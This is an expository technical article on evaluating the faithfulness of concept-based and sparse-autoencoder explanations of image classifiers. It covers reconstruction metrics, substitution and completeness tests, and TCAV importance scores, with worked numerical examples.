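# Testing whether concept and sparse-feature explanations of vision models are faithful

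## What concept explanations claim and what has to be tested

Concept-based explanations describe how an image-recognition model reaches its output in terms people can name, such as stripes, wheels, fur or the colour red. They are meant to address a general problem with neural networks, which is that people can't interpret the numbers inside them and so can't tell whether a model is right for a good reason or a bad one. An older kind of explanation, the heatmap, colours the pixels that counted most towards a prediction but doesn't show what about those pixels mattered.

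Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, discuss a picture of a man on the Moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap does little to explain the mistake. Their method, also named CRAFT, attributes the mistake to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people who clear snow from a driveway tend to wear ski pants. This explanation is plausible, but tests are needed to find out whether it describes what happened inside the network.

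### The encoder, the head and the numbers between them

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer gives every class a raw score, the logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. To explain such a model by concepts, an analyst picks one layer and cuts the chain there:

$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $h$ is the encoder (every layer up to the cut) and $g$ is the head (every layer after it). The encoder outputs the activations $a = h(x)$, a vector with $p$ entries, which the head takes as input. This notation follows *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023); the CRAFT paper swaps $g$ and $h$.

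Many vision models produce more than one such vector per image. A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of square patches and computes an activation vector for each, often with one extra vector for the whole image. A concept can therefore be active in one patch and inactive in another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses the concept's highest value across all patches as its single value for the image.

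Some widely used vision models have no classification head, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They return only activations, so there is no prediction for a concept to influence until someone adds a head for a specific task. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, for instance with a head that assigns each image patch to a category such as sand or grass.

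The choice of where to cut the network also matters, because an explanation describes one layer and different layers yield different concepts. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) chose a late layer of the classifier Inception-V3 as a compromise, because earlier layers group textures and colours better and later ones group objects better. Near the output, the separate concepts that make up a class tend to merge, so CRAFT goes back to an earlier layer when a concept looks muddled.

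### A concept vector from labelled pictures

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for "striped", the analyst collects photographs of striped things, about 30 in some of the paper's experiments, and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the encoder and trains a linear classifier to separate the resulting activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side. Adding a small amount of it to an image's activations raises the classifier's score for "striped".

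One weakness of this method is that it always returns a vector. Kim and colleagues note that it does so even for a "concept" made of randomly chosen images, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times against different random images, and reject concepts whose scores are not consistent across runs.

A vector also picks up whatever its example pictures happen to share. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that a vector for red means "not green" and "not blue" as well, because the vectors of mutually exclusive concepts point away from each other. Where red was correlated with triangles in a model's training pictures, the vectors for the two concepts became entangled, so a test of "red" on that model is partly a test of "triangle".

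### Concepts without labels

Labelled examples only help with concepts that someone has thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to remove this limit with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which roughly correspond to objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to full image size, runs it through the encoder and groups the resulting activations with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters around their averages. ACE then drops the outliers and treats each cluster as a concept. For police vans, the important clusters included the tyre and the police logo.

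CRAFT uses rectangular crops in place of segments, since the blank filling around a segment can itself disturb the activations. It then breaks the table of activations into non-negative parts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that these procedures, which look quite different, all solve one problem. Stack the activations of $n$ images, crops or patches into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and look for two smaller tables such that

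$$A \approx UV^\top, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} U_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The columns $v_1,\dots,v_k$ of $V$ are the concept vectors, which together form the dictionary. The entry $U_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $j$ in image $i$. Every method minimises the squared difference between $A$ and $UV^\top$, but the methods differ in how they restrict $U$ and $V$.

| Method | Restriction | What follows from it |
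|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | each row of $U$ holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros | one concept per segment; no mixtures |
| Principal component analysis | concept vectors at right angles to each other | lowest error for a given $k$, but a dog's head that appears in every dog picture can go missing, and reconstructions can contain negative values the network never produces |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | no negative entries in $U$ or $V$ | concepts can only add up, like parts of a whole |
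| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes $U$; few non-zero entries per row | room for many more concepts than activations |

### Why not read the neurons

The simplest dictionary sets $V$ to the identity matrix, so that each neuron is its own concept and the reconstruction is perfect. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it is not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Polysemanticity also makes connections hard to interpret, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

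The usual explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons because the network needs more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with colours. If red is $(1,0)$ and blue is $(0,1)$, then purple is $(1,1)$, so two numbers represent three features. Sharing works as long as only a few features are active at a time, because they then seldom interfere with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small artificial networks, for example by fitting five features into two dimensions and varying how often each occurred.

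If that account is right, the meaningful units are directions that run across many neurons. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) separated polysemantic neurons into such directions in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. A measurement on CLIP also supports this account. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best units of one type of sparse autoencoder, with as many units as the layer had neurons, scored between 0.57 and 0.73. These scores are for the best units, not typical ones, but because the widths were equal, they suggest that sparse training itself helps, apart from any benefit of having more units.

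### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. It has two steps:

$$u = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b .$$

The first step turns the $p$ activations into $k$ values, most of them zero. The second turns those values into an approximation $\hat a$ of the activations, called the reconstruction. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the concept vector $v_j$, so the reconstruction again has the form $UV^\top$, with a constant shift $b$ added. Usually $k$ is much larger than $p$. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, for example, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) expanded the 1,536 activations of each DINOv2 layer into 12,288 sparse features.

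A sparse feature consists of a rule in $W_{\text{enc}}$ that switches it on and a direction $v_j$ that it adds to the reconstruction. We can learn about the rule by looking at images that activate the feature, but we learn much less from them about how $v_j$ affects the head's output.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(u),$$

where $S$ is a penalty on activity and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. Neither term contains a human label or the head $g$. Nothing in the training therefore pushes a feature to match a nameable concept, or to matter for the output. The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

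- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the $u_j$. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this penalty also shrinks the features that ought to be active.
- TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest values for each input, zero the rest and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the $nK$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, intended, simple inputs can use fewer features than complicated ones.
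- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and zero any value below it; Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combine this with a penalty on the bare number of active features.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activations by itself, with the loss $\sum_m \lVert a-\hat a_{1:m}\rVert_2^2$, where $\hat a_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ features.

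The nesting is meant to counter three problems that sparsity can cause. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes them with examples mostly from language models. A general feature can split, so that separate features for commas, full stops and question marks replace one for "punctuation mark". A specialised feature can absorb part of a general one, which then represents "female names except Lily". Or two independent things that occur together can fuse into one feature, such as "red triangle", because sparsity favours one active unit over two. In each case the reconstruction stays good, so the problem does not show up in the loss.

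Rajamanoharan and colleagues call an SAE "faithful" when its reconstruction error is small. An explanation is faithful when it is true of the model's own computation, and a small reconstruction error is far from enough to show that. The hoped-for link between the two is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that activations are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a human concept. Chiaburu and colleagues split the hypothesis into its checkable parts (more directions than dimensions, little overlap between directions, few of them active at once) and argue that these are at most necessary conditions. A dictionary could meet all of them and still contain no direction that a person would recognise.

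### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "the model saw a zebra because of stripes", backed by a sparse feature $j$ labeled "stripes", contains three claims.

*Capture*: the dictionary reproduces the activations, $\hat a \approx a$, without losing what the head needs.

*Response*: feature $j$ switches on for stripes, and not for something that merely comes along with them.

*Dependence*: the zebra logit changes when $u_j$ changes and everything else stays put.

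Any of these claims can hold while another fails. When the neurons themselves serve as the dictionary, capture is perfect, but response is poor for the cat-and-car neuron. A feature can also track stripes closely while the head makes no use of its direction. Stevens and colleagues argue for experiments because a correlation between activations and a concept does not show that the concept drives the prediction. If feature $j$ actually responds to the dry grass around zebras, removing it may lower the zebra logit a good deal, so dependence holds even though the explanation is wrong. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of background cue.

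Dependence can also hold without capture. When Stevens and colleagues edit a feature, they add the reconstruction error $a-\hat a$ back in, so whatever the dictionary missed reaches the head unchanged. This makes the experiment cleaner because it isolates the effect of the edit. But a stripes feature may have a real effect on the logit even if most of what the model uses is in the reconstruction error, which no feature describes.

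Each claim calls for different tests. Reconstruction measures test capture. Tests of response locate the part of an image that drives a feature, compare features with human labels and edited images, or check whether people can name a feature consistently. Importance scores such as TCAV estimate dependence, and ablation, deletion and insertion tests check those estimates by removing or restoring concepts inside the model. Known-answer experiments and random baselines calibrate the tests for all of these claims. Concept bottleneck models, which predict through a layer of named concepts, depend on that layer by design, but a unit labelled "stripes" may still respond to something else.

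Saying that a model made a prediction "because" of a concept is also ambiguous. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that, if left unchanged, is enough to keep the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set that, if changed, is enough to alter it. Stripes alone might be enough to keep the prediction "zebra", but the model might still predict "zebra" without them because of the animal's mane and outline. An insertion test and a deletion test can therefore disagree about the same concept without either being faulty. Checking every combination is rarely practical because the number of subsets doubles with each added concept, and 20 concepts give more than a million. Practical tests therefore remove concepts in one order or in a sample of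 orders.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Most later work uses this distinction. They wrote about language models, but it applies unchanged to vision models. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge reads alongside a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

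They also show how a user study can mislead, and they advise keeping human judgements of quality out of tests of faithfulness altogether. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents the model. Besides, anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

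An explanation can also seem implausible and still be faithful. For the class "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. A person rating that explanation would probably mark it down. But Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48, so a network could easily have learned to rely on jerseys. If it did, a low rating would penalise the method for finding a real flaw in the model.

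Human labels can be used to test claims about response but not claims about dependence, because a good match with labels isn't evidence about the model's reasons. "This feature switches on for stripes" is a claim about response, and people can say which images have stripes. Klotz and colleagues use annotations in this way, as a stand-in for human judgement of what a feature means. They also add pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, because a feature's agreement with a label may come from something that tends to appear alongside the labelled attribute.

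The central difficulty is that human labels record what is in an image, not what the model used. The labels for a basketball photograph might correctly list a ball, a jersey, a hoop and a wooden floor without showing which of them affected the logit. More annotators or finer labels would not help, because the missing information is about the network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point for language models. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task or kind of input, because any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out.

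Researchers commonly use two substitutes for the missing answer. One is to change the activations and record how the head's output changes. This shows how the model responds to that particular change, but the edited activations may be ones that no real image would produce. The other is to design the training data so that the right answer is at least roughly known in advance, as Kim and colleagues did for one of their tests, and compare the explanation with it. This comes closest to real ground truth, but the result holds for the model trained on that data, and extending it to an ordinary model requires an extra assumption.

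## Check how much of the model's activations the concepts reconstruct

Most importance scores for concepts are computed by feeding the head a reconstruction $\hat a$ instead of the real activations $a$. If the two differ in ways that affect the output, the scores describe a slightly different model. So the first thing to check is capture, meaning how closely $\hat a$ matches $a$ and how many concepts are needed to reach that match.

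### The usual measurements

Researchers express closeness as one of two ratios. With $\hat A$ for the table of reconstructions and $\bar a$ for the average activation vector, they are

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\lVert A-\hat A\rVert_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F},\qquad \text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i\lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert_2^2}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Explained variance measures the improvement over returning the average vector for every image. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than the average, and negative for anything worse. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained instead, which is 1 minus the explained variance. Explained variance uses squared norms while relative error does not, so the two can't be compared directly across papers. For activations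 that average zero, a relative error of 0.5 is equivalent to an explained variance of 75%.

Plain mean squared error, which Olson and colleagues use, depends on how large the activations are, so it can't be compared across layers or networks. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance for this reason.

Neither ratio means much without the $L_0$, the number of non-zero entries in $u$, averaged over inputs. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports both explained variance and $L_0$ for SAEs trained on CLIP with different sparsity penalties. In the first layer, a penalty ten times weaker raised explained variance from 0.89 to 0.99, but also raised the number of active features per patch from 57 to 598. In the second layer, the weakest penalty gave an explained variance of 0.98 with 1,479 active features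 per patch. Each patch has only 768 activations in this model, so someone interpreting the SAE's output would have more numbers to examine than in the original activations. Even 57 active features per patch add up to about 2,860 feature activations over a whole image.

We can also measure how far reconstructions lie from real activations. The head learned from activations that the encoder produces, so its output on very different ones may be weak evidence of how it normally works. One method compares the full set of reconstructions with the full set of activations, using the average distance that points would have to move to turn one set into the other. Another measures how far each reconstruction lies from nearby real activations.

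### The comparison that established these checks

Fel and colleagues brought these measurements together in 2023 to compare principal component analysis (PCA), k-means and non-negative factorisation. They applied each method to the penultimate layer of three classifiers, EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images for each, and averaged the scores over the classes. The ResNet-50 results were:

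| Method | Relative error (lower is better) | Share of zeros in $U$ (higher is sparser) | Distance between clouds (lower is better) | Distance to real activations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The paper defines sparsity as the share of non-zero entries, but its values only make sense as the share of zeros. K-means is the sparsest method by design, and it scores 0.95.

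As expected, PCA had the lowest error on all three networks, but it used every concept for every input. Non-negative factorisation came within 0.03 of PCA's error on each network while leaving between 44% and 68% of the entries at zero. Fel and colleagues recommend it as the best balance, though the case for it is weaker on the two distance measures. On ResNet-50, it tied with k-means on both measures, and PCA had the smallest distance between clouds.

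All of these errors are large, so an explanation built on any of these dictionaries leaves out a good deal of what the head receives. If the error is a ratio of lengths, PCA's 0.54 means that the missing part has about 29% of the squared length of the activations.

### Typical values for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations much better. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, compared dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, with 90% of the entries at zero. Standard SAEs explained 84–90% of the variance, and two variants of non-negative factorisation explained 55% and 67%. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 30 active features per patch, which explained between 78.5% and 97% of the variance across CLIP, DINOv2 and two other vision transformers. A vision SAE with a few dozen active features therefore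 typically explains roughly 80–97% of the variance. The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* explained 99.8% with a dictionary of 8,192 features, but aircraft photographs vary much less than ImageNet images.

Dictionary size seems to matter less than the number of active features. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries on activation-like summaries of satellite data. With 16 active features, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 features changed explained variance by less than 0.01. Learning the concept vectors mattered more. A dictionary of frozen random vectors left 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for a trained one.

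The best reconstructions can come from concept vectors that look unlike any real activation. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured this with the score

$$1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_i\,\cos(v_j,a_i),$$

which is 0 when every concept vector points the same way as some real activation. The TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance but scored 0.55. Convex non-negative factorisation explained only 55% and scored 0.09. Their own variant, which builds each concept vector by averaging real activations and allows a small correction, managed 89% and 0.06, so there is no strict trade-off.

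It's less clear that 0.55 is a fault. If activations are mixtures of concepts, we shouldn't expect a vector for "stripes" alone to resemble the activations of a whole patch. The paper's more specific worry is that changing activations along a direction unrelated to the data may not engage any mechanism in the network. This worry matters most for tests that add or remove concepts.

### What the unexplained part can hide

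Explained variance gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In some transformers a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation, because a few patches have enormous activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction held 96.2% of the variance in a middle layer of DINOv2-base. Their SAEs left just 1.3% of the total variance unexplained. But they rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error fell in the other 3.8%:

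$$\text{unexplained outside the dominant direction}\approx\frac{0.013}{1-0.962}\approx 0.34.$$

A dictionary that appears to miss about 1% of the activations therefore misses about a third of everything outside one direction.

DINOv2 also has a version with registers, which are extra slots where the network can store such values instead of in image patches. In that version, the largest direction held only 4% of the variance, and the SAEs left 43% of the total variance unexplained. That unexplained share was over thirty times higher than in the version without registers, though the error outside the largest direction rose only from 34% to 44%. These were small SAEs trained on 512 images, so the absolute errors probably overstate what a well-trained SAE would miss. But at any scale, a direction that holds most of the variance can mask errors in the rest, and Ro and colleagues describe similar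 high-magnitude patches in CLIP. Anyone reporting explained variance for a vision transformer should also report it with the largest direction removed.

A small remainder can also be the part that matters. In the penultimate layer a class's logit is a weighted sum of the activations, $w\cdot a$ plus a constant, so the error in the logit is

$$w\cdot(a-\hat a).$$

Suppose a layer has two activations with variances 99 and 1, and the logit depends only on the second. A dictionary that reproduces the first perfectly and omits the second explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information that determines the logit. A dictionary can also have a large reconstruction error that affects no class, if the error lies in a direction that doesn't change the logits. No reconstruction score can distinguish these cases, because the score is computed without the classification head.

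### The substitution test

The substitution test addresses this by including the head. It runs an image through the encoder, replaces $a$ with $\hat a$, runs the rest of the model and compares $g(\hat a)$ with $g(a)$. The comparison can use accuracy, logits or the model's loss.

A common summary is "loss recovered", which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for language-model SAEs, define as

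$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. A score of 1 means that the substitution costs nothing. The trouble is that the score depends heavily on how badly the model does with zeros, as two of the CLIP SAEs show:

| Layer of CLIP | Original loss | With reconstruction | With zeros | Loss recovered |
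|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.41 | 3.50 | 4.34 | 90% |
| Second | 3.41 | 4.52 | 16.31 | 91% |

The second layer has the slightly better score, but its reconstruction raised the loss by 1.11, compared with 0.09 for the first. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 1.11 means the model gives the right answer about a third of the probability it gave before. The second layer still scores well because the score compares the reconstruction with zeroing the layer's output, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. It is better to publish the losses themselves.

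*Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision models, reports that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions lowered the loss for some CLIP and DINO SAEs, and that in one set of CLIP SAEs the effect grew in later layers. One suggestion is that the SAE removes noise, but nobody has established the mechanism. The lower loss is good news for someone who wants a better classifier, but a warning for someone who wants to explain the original one, because a model with different outputs is doing something different. The right comparison is between the two models' logits on each image, because accuracy can stay the same while the model gets different images wrong.

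The result also depends on the test data. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs in a model that takes both pictures and text. Replacing the activations for the image parts of the input lowered accuracy on questions about pictures only slightly, but replacing those for the text as well brought it down almost to chance. This is probably because the SAEs had learned mainly from image captions, while the test used harder multiple-choice questions. A good result on one kind of input doesn't guarantee a good result on another, so the test should use images like those the explanation will be about.

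### The completeness score

Some concept sets come without a way to rebuild the activations. An analyst might have twenty concept vectors from labelled pictures and want to know whether they cover what the model needs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this. For each part of an image they multiply the activations by each concept vector, set low values to zero and rescale the result. This gives the concept scores $s(x)$. They then train a small network $m$, with 500 hidden units in their experiments, to turn the concept scores back into activations that the unchanged head can use. The completeness score is

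$$\eta=\frac{\max_m \text{accuracy}\big[g(m(s(x)))\big]-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy}\big[f(x)\big]-\text{chance}}.$$

For example, if a problem has ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, and the head is right 74% of the time when it gets only the activations $m$ can rebuild from the concepts, the completeness score is $(74-10)/(90-10)=64/80=0.8$. The concepts are enough to recover 80% of the model's advantage over guessing.

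The score applies to the set of concepts as a whole. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that checks whether an odd number of its concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If the set is missing one concept, the rest predict the model's output no better than chance, so the set scores 0. Adding the missing concept raises the score to 1. A low score therefore shows that something needed is missing, but the concepts already in the set may still be relevant.

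A high score is harder to interpret because of the learned network $m$. Training adjusts $m$ until the head gives correct labels, so $m$ can use any information in the concept scores that helps to predict the class, whether or not the original model used it. Keeping the head fixed limits this less than it seems to, since $m$ only has to produce some activations for each class that the head classifies correctly. The vectors don't have to be meaningful either. If we ignore the thresholding and rescaling, a linear $m$ can restore the activations exactly even from random vectors, as long as there are at least as many independent vectors as activations. So a high completeness score shows that the concept scores contain the information needed to predict the class, but not that the model uses the concepts. The score is most informative when there are few concepts.

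The formula also compares accuracy on the true labels and doesn't measure how often the two versions of the model agree. If the original model is 90% accurate, the version that uses the concepts could also be 90% accurate but misclassify a different 10% of the images.

### A perfect reconstruction with the wrong concept

Fel and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that a "grass" concept might help reconstruct the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard without helping the network recognise the dog.

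Let the activations be $a=(\text{stripes},\text{grass})$, and let the zebra logit equal the first of them. The network ignores grass when it decides about zebras. Suppose every training photograph has both or neither, so $a$ is always $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$. Now fit a dictionary with a single concept vector that merges the two:

$$v=\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2},\qquad u=a\cdot v,\qquad \hat a=u\,v.$$

For a zebra on grass, $u=\sqrt2$ and $\hat a=(1,1)$. For an empty scene, both are zero. The relative error is 0, explained variance is 100%, every reconstruction equals a real activation, and at most one feature is active. The substitution test gives the right logits. A sparsity penalty favors this kind of merging, as in the "red triangle" case. If the penalty is on the sum of the feature values, that sum is 1.41 for each zebra with the merged vector and 2 with the correct, separate vectors for stripes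 and grass.

Then someone tests a photograph of grass with no zebra, $a=(0,1)$. Now $u=1/\sqrt2$ and

$$\hat a=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0.5,\,0.5).$$

The reconstruction gives a zebra logit of 0.5, whereas the real model gives 0. A zebra on bare ground, $(1,0)$, has the same reconstruction, so its logit is also 0.5, whereas the real model gives 1. The dictionary therefore loses the information that the model uses to distinguish the two pictures.

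The completeness score can also be high for a concept the model doesn't use. Suppose an analyst proposes grass as the only concept for a logit that never depends on grass. On the training photographs, $m$ can copy the grass value into both positions. The head then gets every picture right, so grass has a completeness score of 1.

An analyst can detect this only with pictures that break the pairing, because held-out photographs from the same source contain it too. On the grass-only image, the relative error rises from 0 to 0.71. It is therefore worth measuring reconstruction on unfamiliar images, as Olson and colleagues did for SAEs trained on ImageNet, using textures, wildlife photographs and other pictures from outside it. They found that the error on these images fell as more features became active, in much the same way across SAE types and dictionary sizes. A general collection like this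 may still lack the combination that matters, so an analyst who suspects a particular pairing has to find or make pictures that separate it.

### Known features in synthetic activations

The zebra layer is contrived, with only two activations and a perfect correlation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link between reconstruction and correct features in a larger setting with no such correlation. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 "true" features, each a random direction. Each sample was a weighted sum of its active features, about 20 on average. They trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct dictionary size (3,200) and the correct target for the number of active features (20). They measured recovery by finding the SAE direction closest to each true one.

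In the more realistic of their two settings, the most common features could appear in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones.

In the easier setting, where every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the task was solvable. The other three types still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200, counting a match as a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK does better because it fixes the number of active features for every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. With 3,200 directions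 in a 100-dimensional space, many combinations of 20 directions come close to any given point, and the training loss doesn't favour the true one.

The experiment is limited evidence about vision models. Real features are unlikely to be random and independent directions, and 71% is lower than most values reported for vision SAEs, so better reconstruction might come with better recovery. But in the realistic setting, the four types had the same score even though one recovered about five times as many features as the others, so a user could not have chosen which SAE to trust by explained variance. The bias toward common features is a particular problem for anyone looking for shortcuts in an image classifier, such as a watermark that appears in a few hundred training pictures. A feature that rare contributes almost nothing to the average error, so a dictionary can miss it completely and still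 score well.

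## Score how much each concept contributes to a prediction

Importance scores are meant to separate the concepts that affect the output from those that only help to reconstruct the activations. Some measure sensitivity, which is how much the logit would change if the image had slightly more of a concept. Others measure contribution, which is how much of the current logit comes from that concept. If a photograph is already full of stripes, adding a few more might not change its zebra logit, so its sensitivity to stripes would be zero even if stripes produced most of that logit.

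### TCAV

Kim and colleagues paired their concept vectors with a sensitivity score, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). For an image with activations $a$ and a concept vector $v$ of length 1, TCAV takes the directional derivative of the logit $g_c$ for class $c$:

$$S_c(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g_c(a+\epsilon v)-g_c(a)}{\epsilon}=\nabla g_c(a)\cdot v .$$

If $v$ stands for stripes and $c$ is "zebra", a positive value means that a tiny step towards stripes raises the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which this is true:

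$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_c : S_c(x)>0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the mean score from repeated training runs differs from 0.5. The test correctly rejected "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that the published code instead compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random images. This is safer because their scores may not average 0.5 in every layer.

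A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small or unstable. Suppose a concept scores 1 in 280 of 500 runs and 0 in the other 220. The mean is 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.022, so the t-value is about 2.7. The concept passes, even though it raises the logit in only 56% of the runs and lowers it in the other 44%.

### Why a slope of 0.01 scores the same as a slope of 5

TCAV uses only the sign of the derivative. This matters most with a linear head, $g_c(a)=w\cdot a+\beta$, where the derivative is $w\cdot v$ for every image. If the derivative is 5 for stripes and 0.01 for a brownish tint, both are positive for every zebra picture, so both concepts score 1.0, although a step towards stripes changes the logit 500 times as much as an equal step towards the tint.

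An irrelevant concept can also score 1.0. Its true direction is perpendicular to $w$, but a vector estimated from a limited set of pictures will be slightly off. The score is then 1 if the error tilts the vector toward $w$ and 0 if it tilts the vector away.

Schrouff and colleagues saw this in a small network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and colour was unrelated to orientation. The network classified every test picture correctly, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of its three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't reflect this difference.

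Adding more random images doesn't necessarily make a TCAV score more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much TCAV scores for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" varied as they added random images. The variance fell at first and then, in many settings, levelled off, even though the concept vectors kept getting more stable. They attribute this to some images of the class having a derivative so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign, which changes the score.

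Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_c(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of image $i$'s derivative, given the uncertainty in the concept vector, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image with a derivative near zero now counts as about a half. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive. Schnoor and colleagues also recommend training one vector on all available images instead of the usual practice of averaging the scores of many vectors trained on smaller batches.

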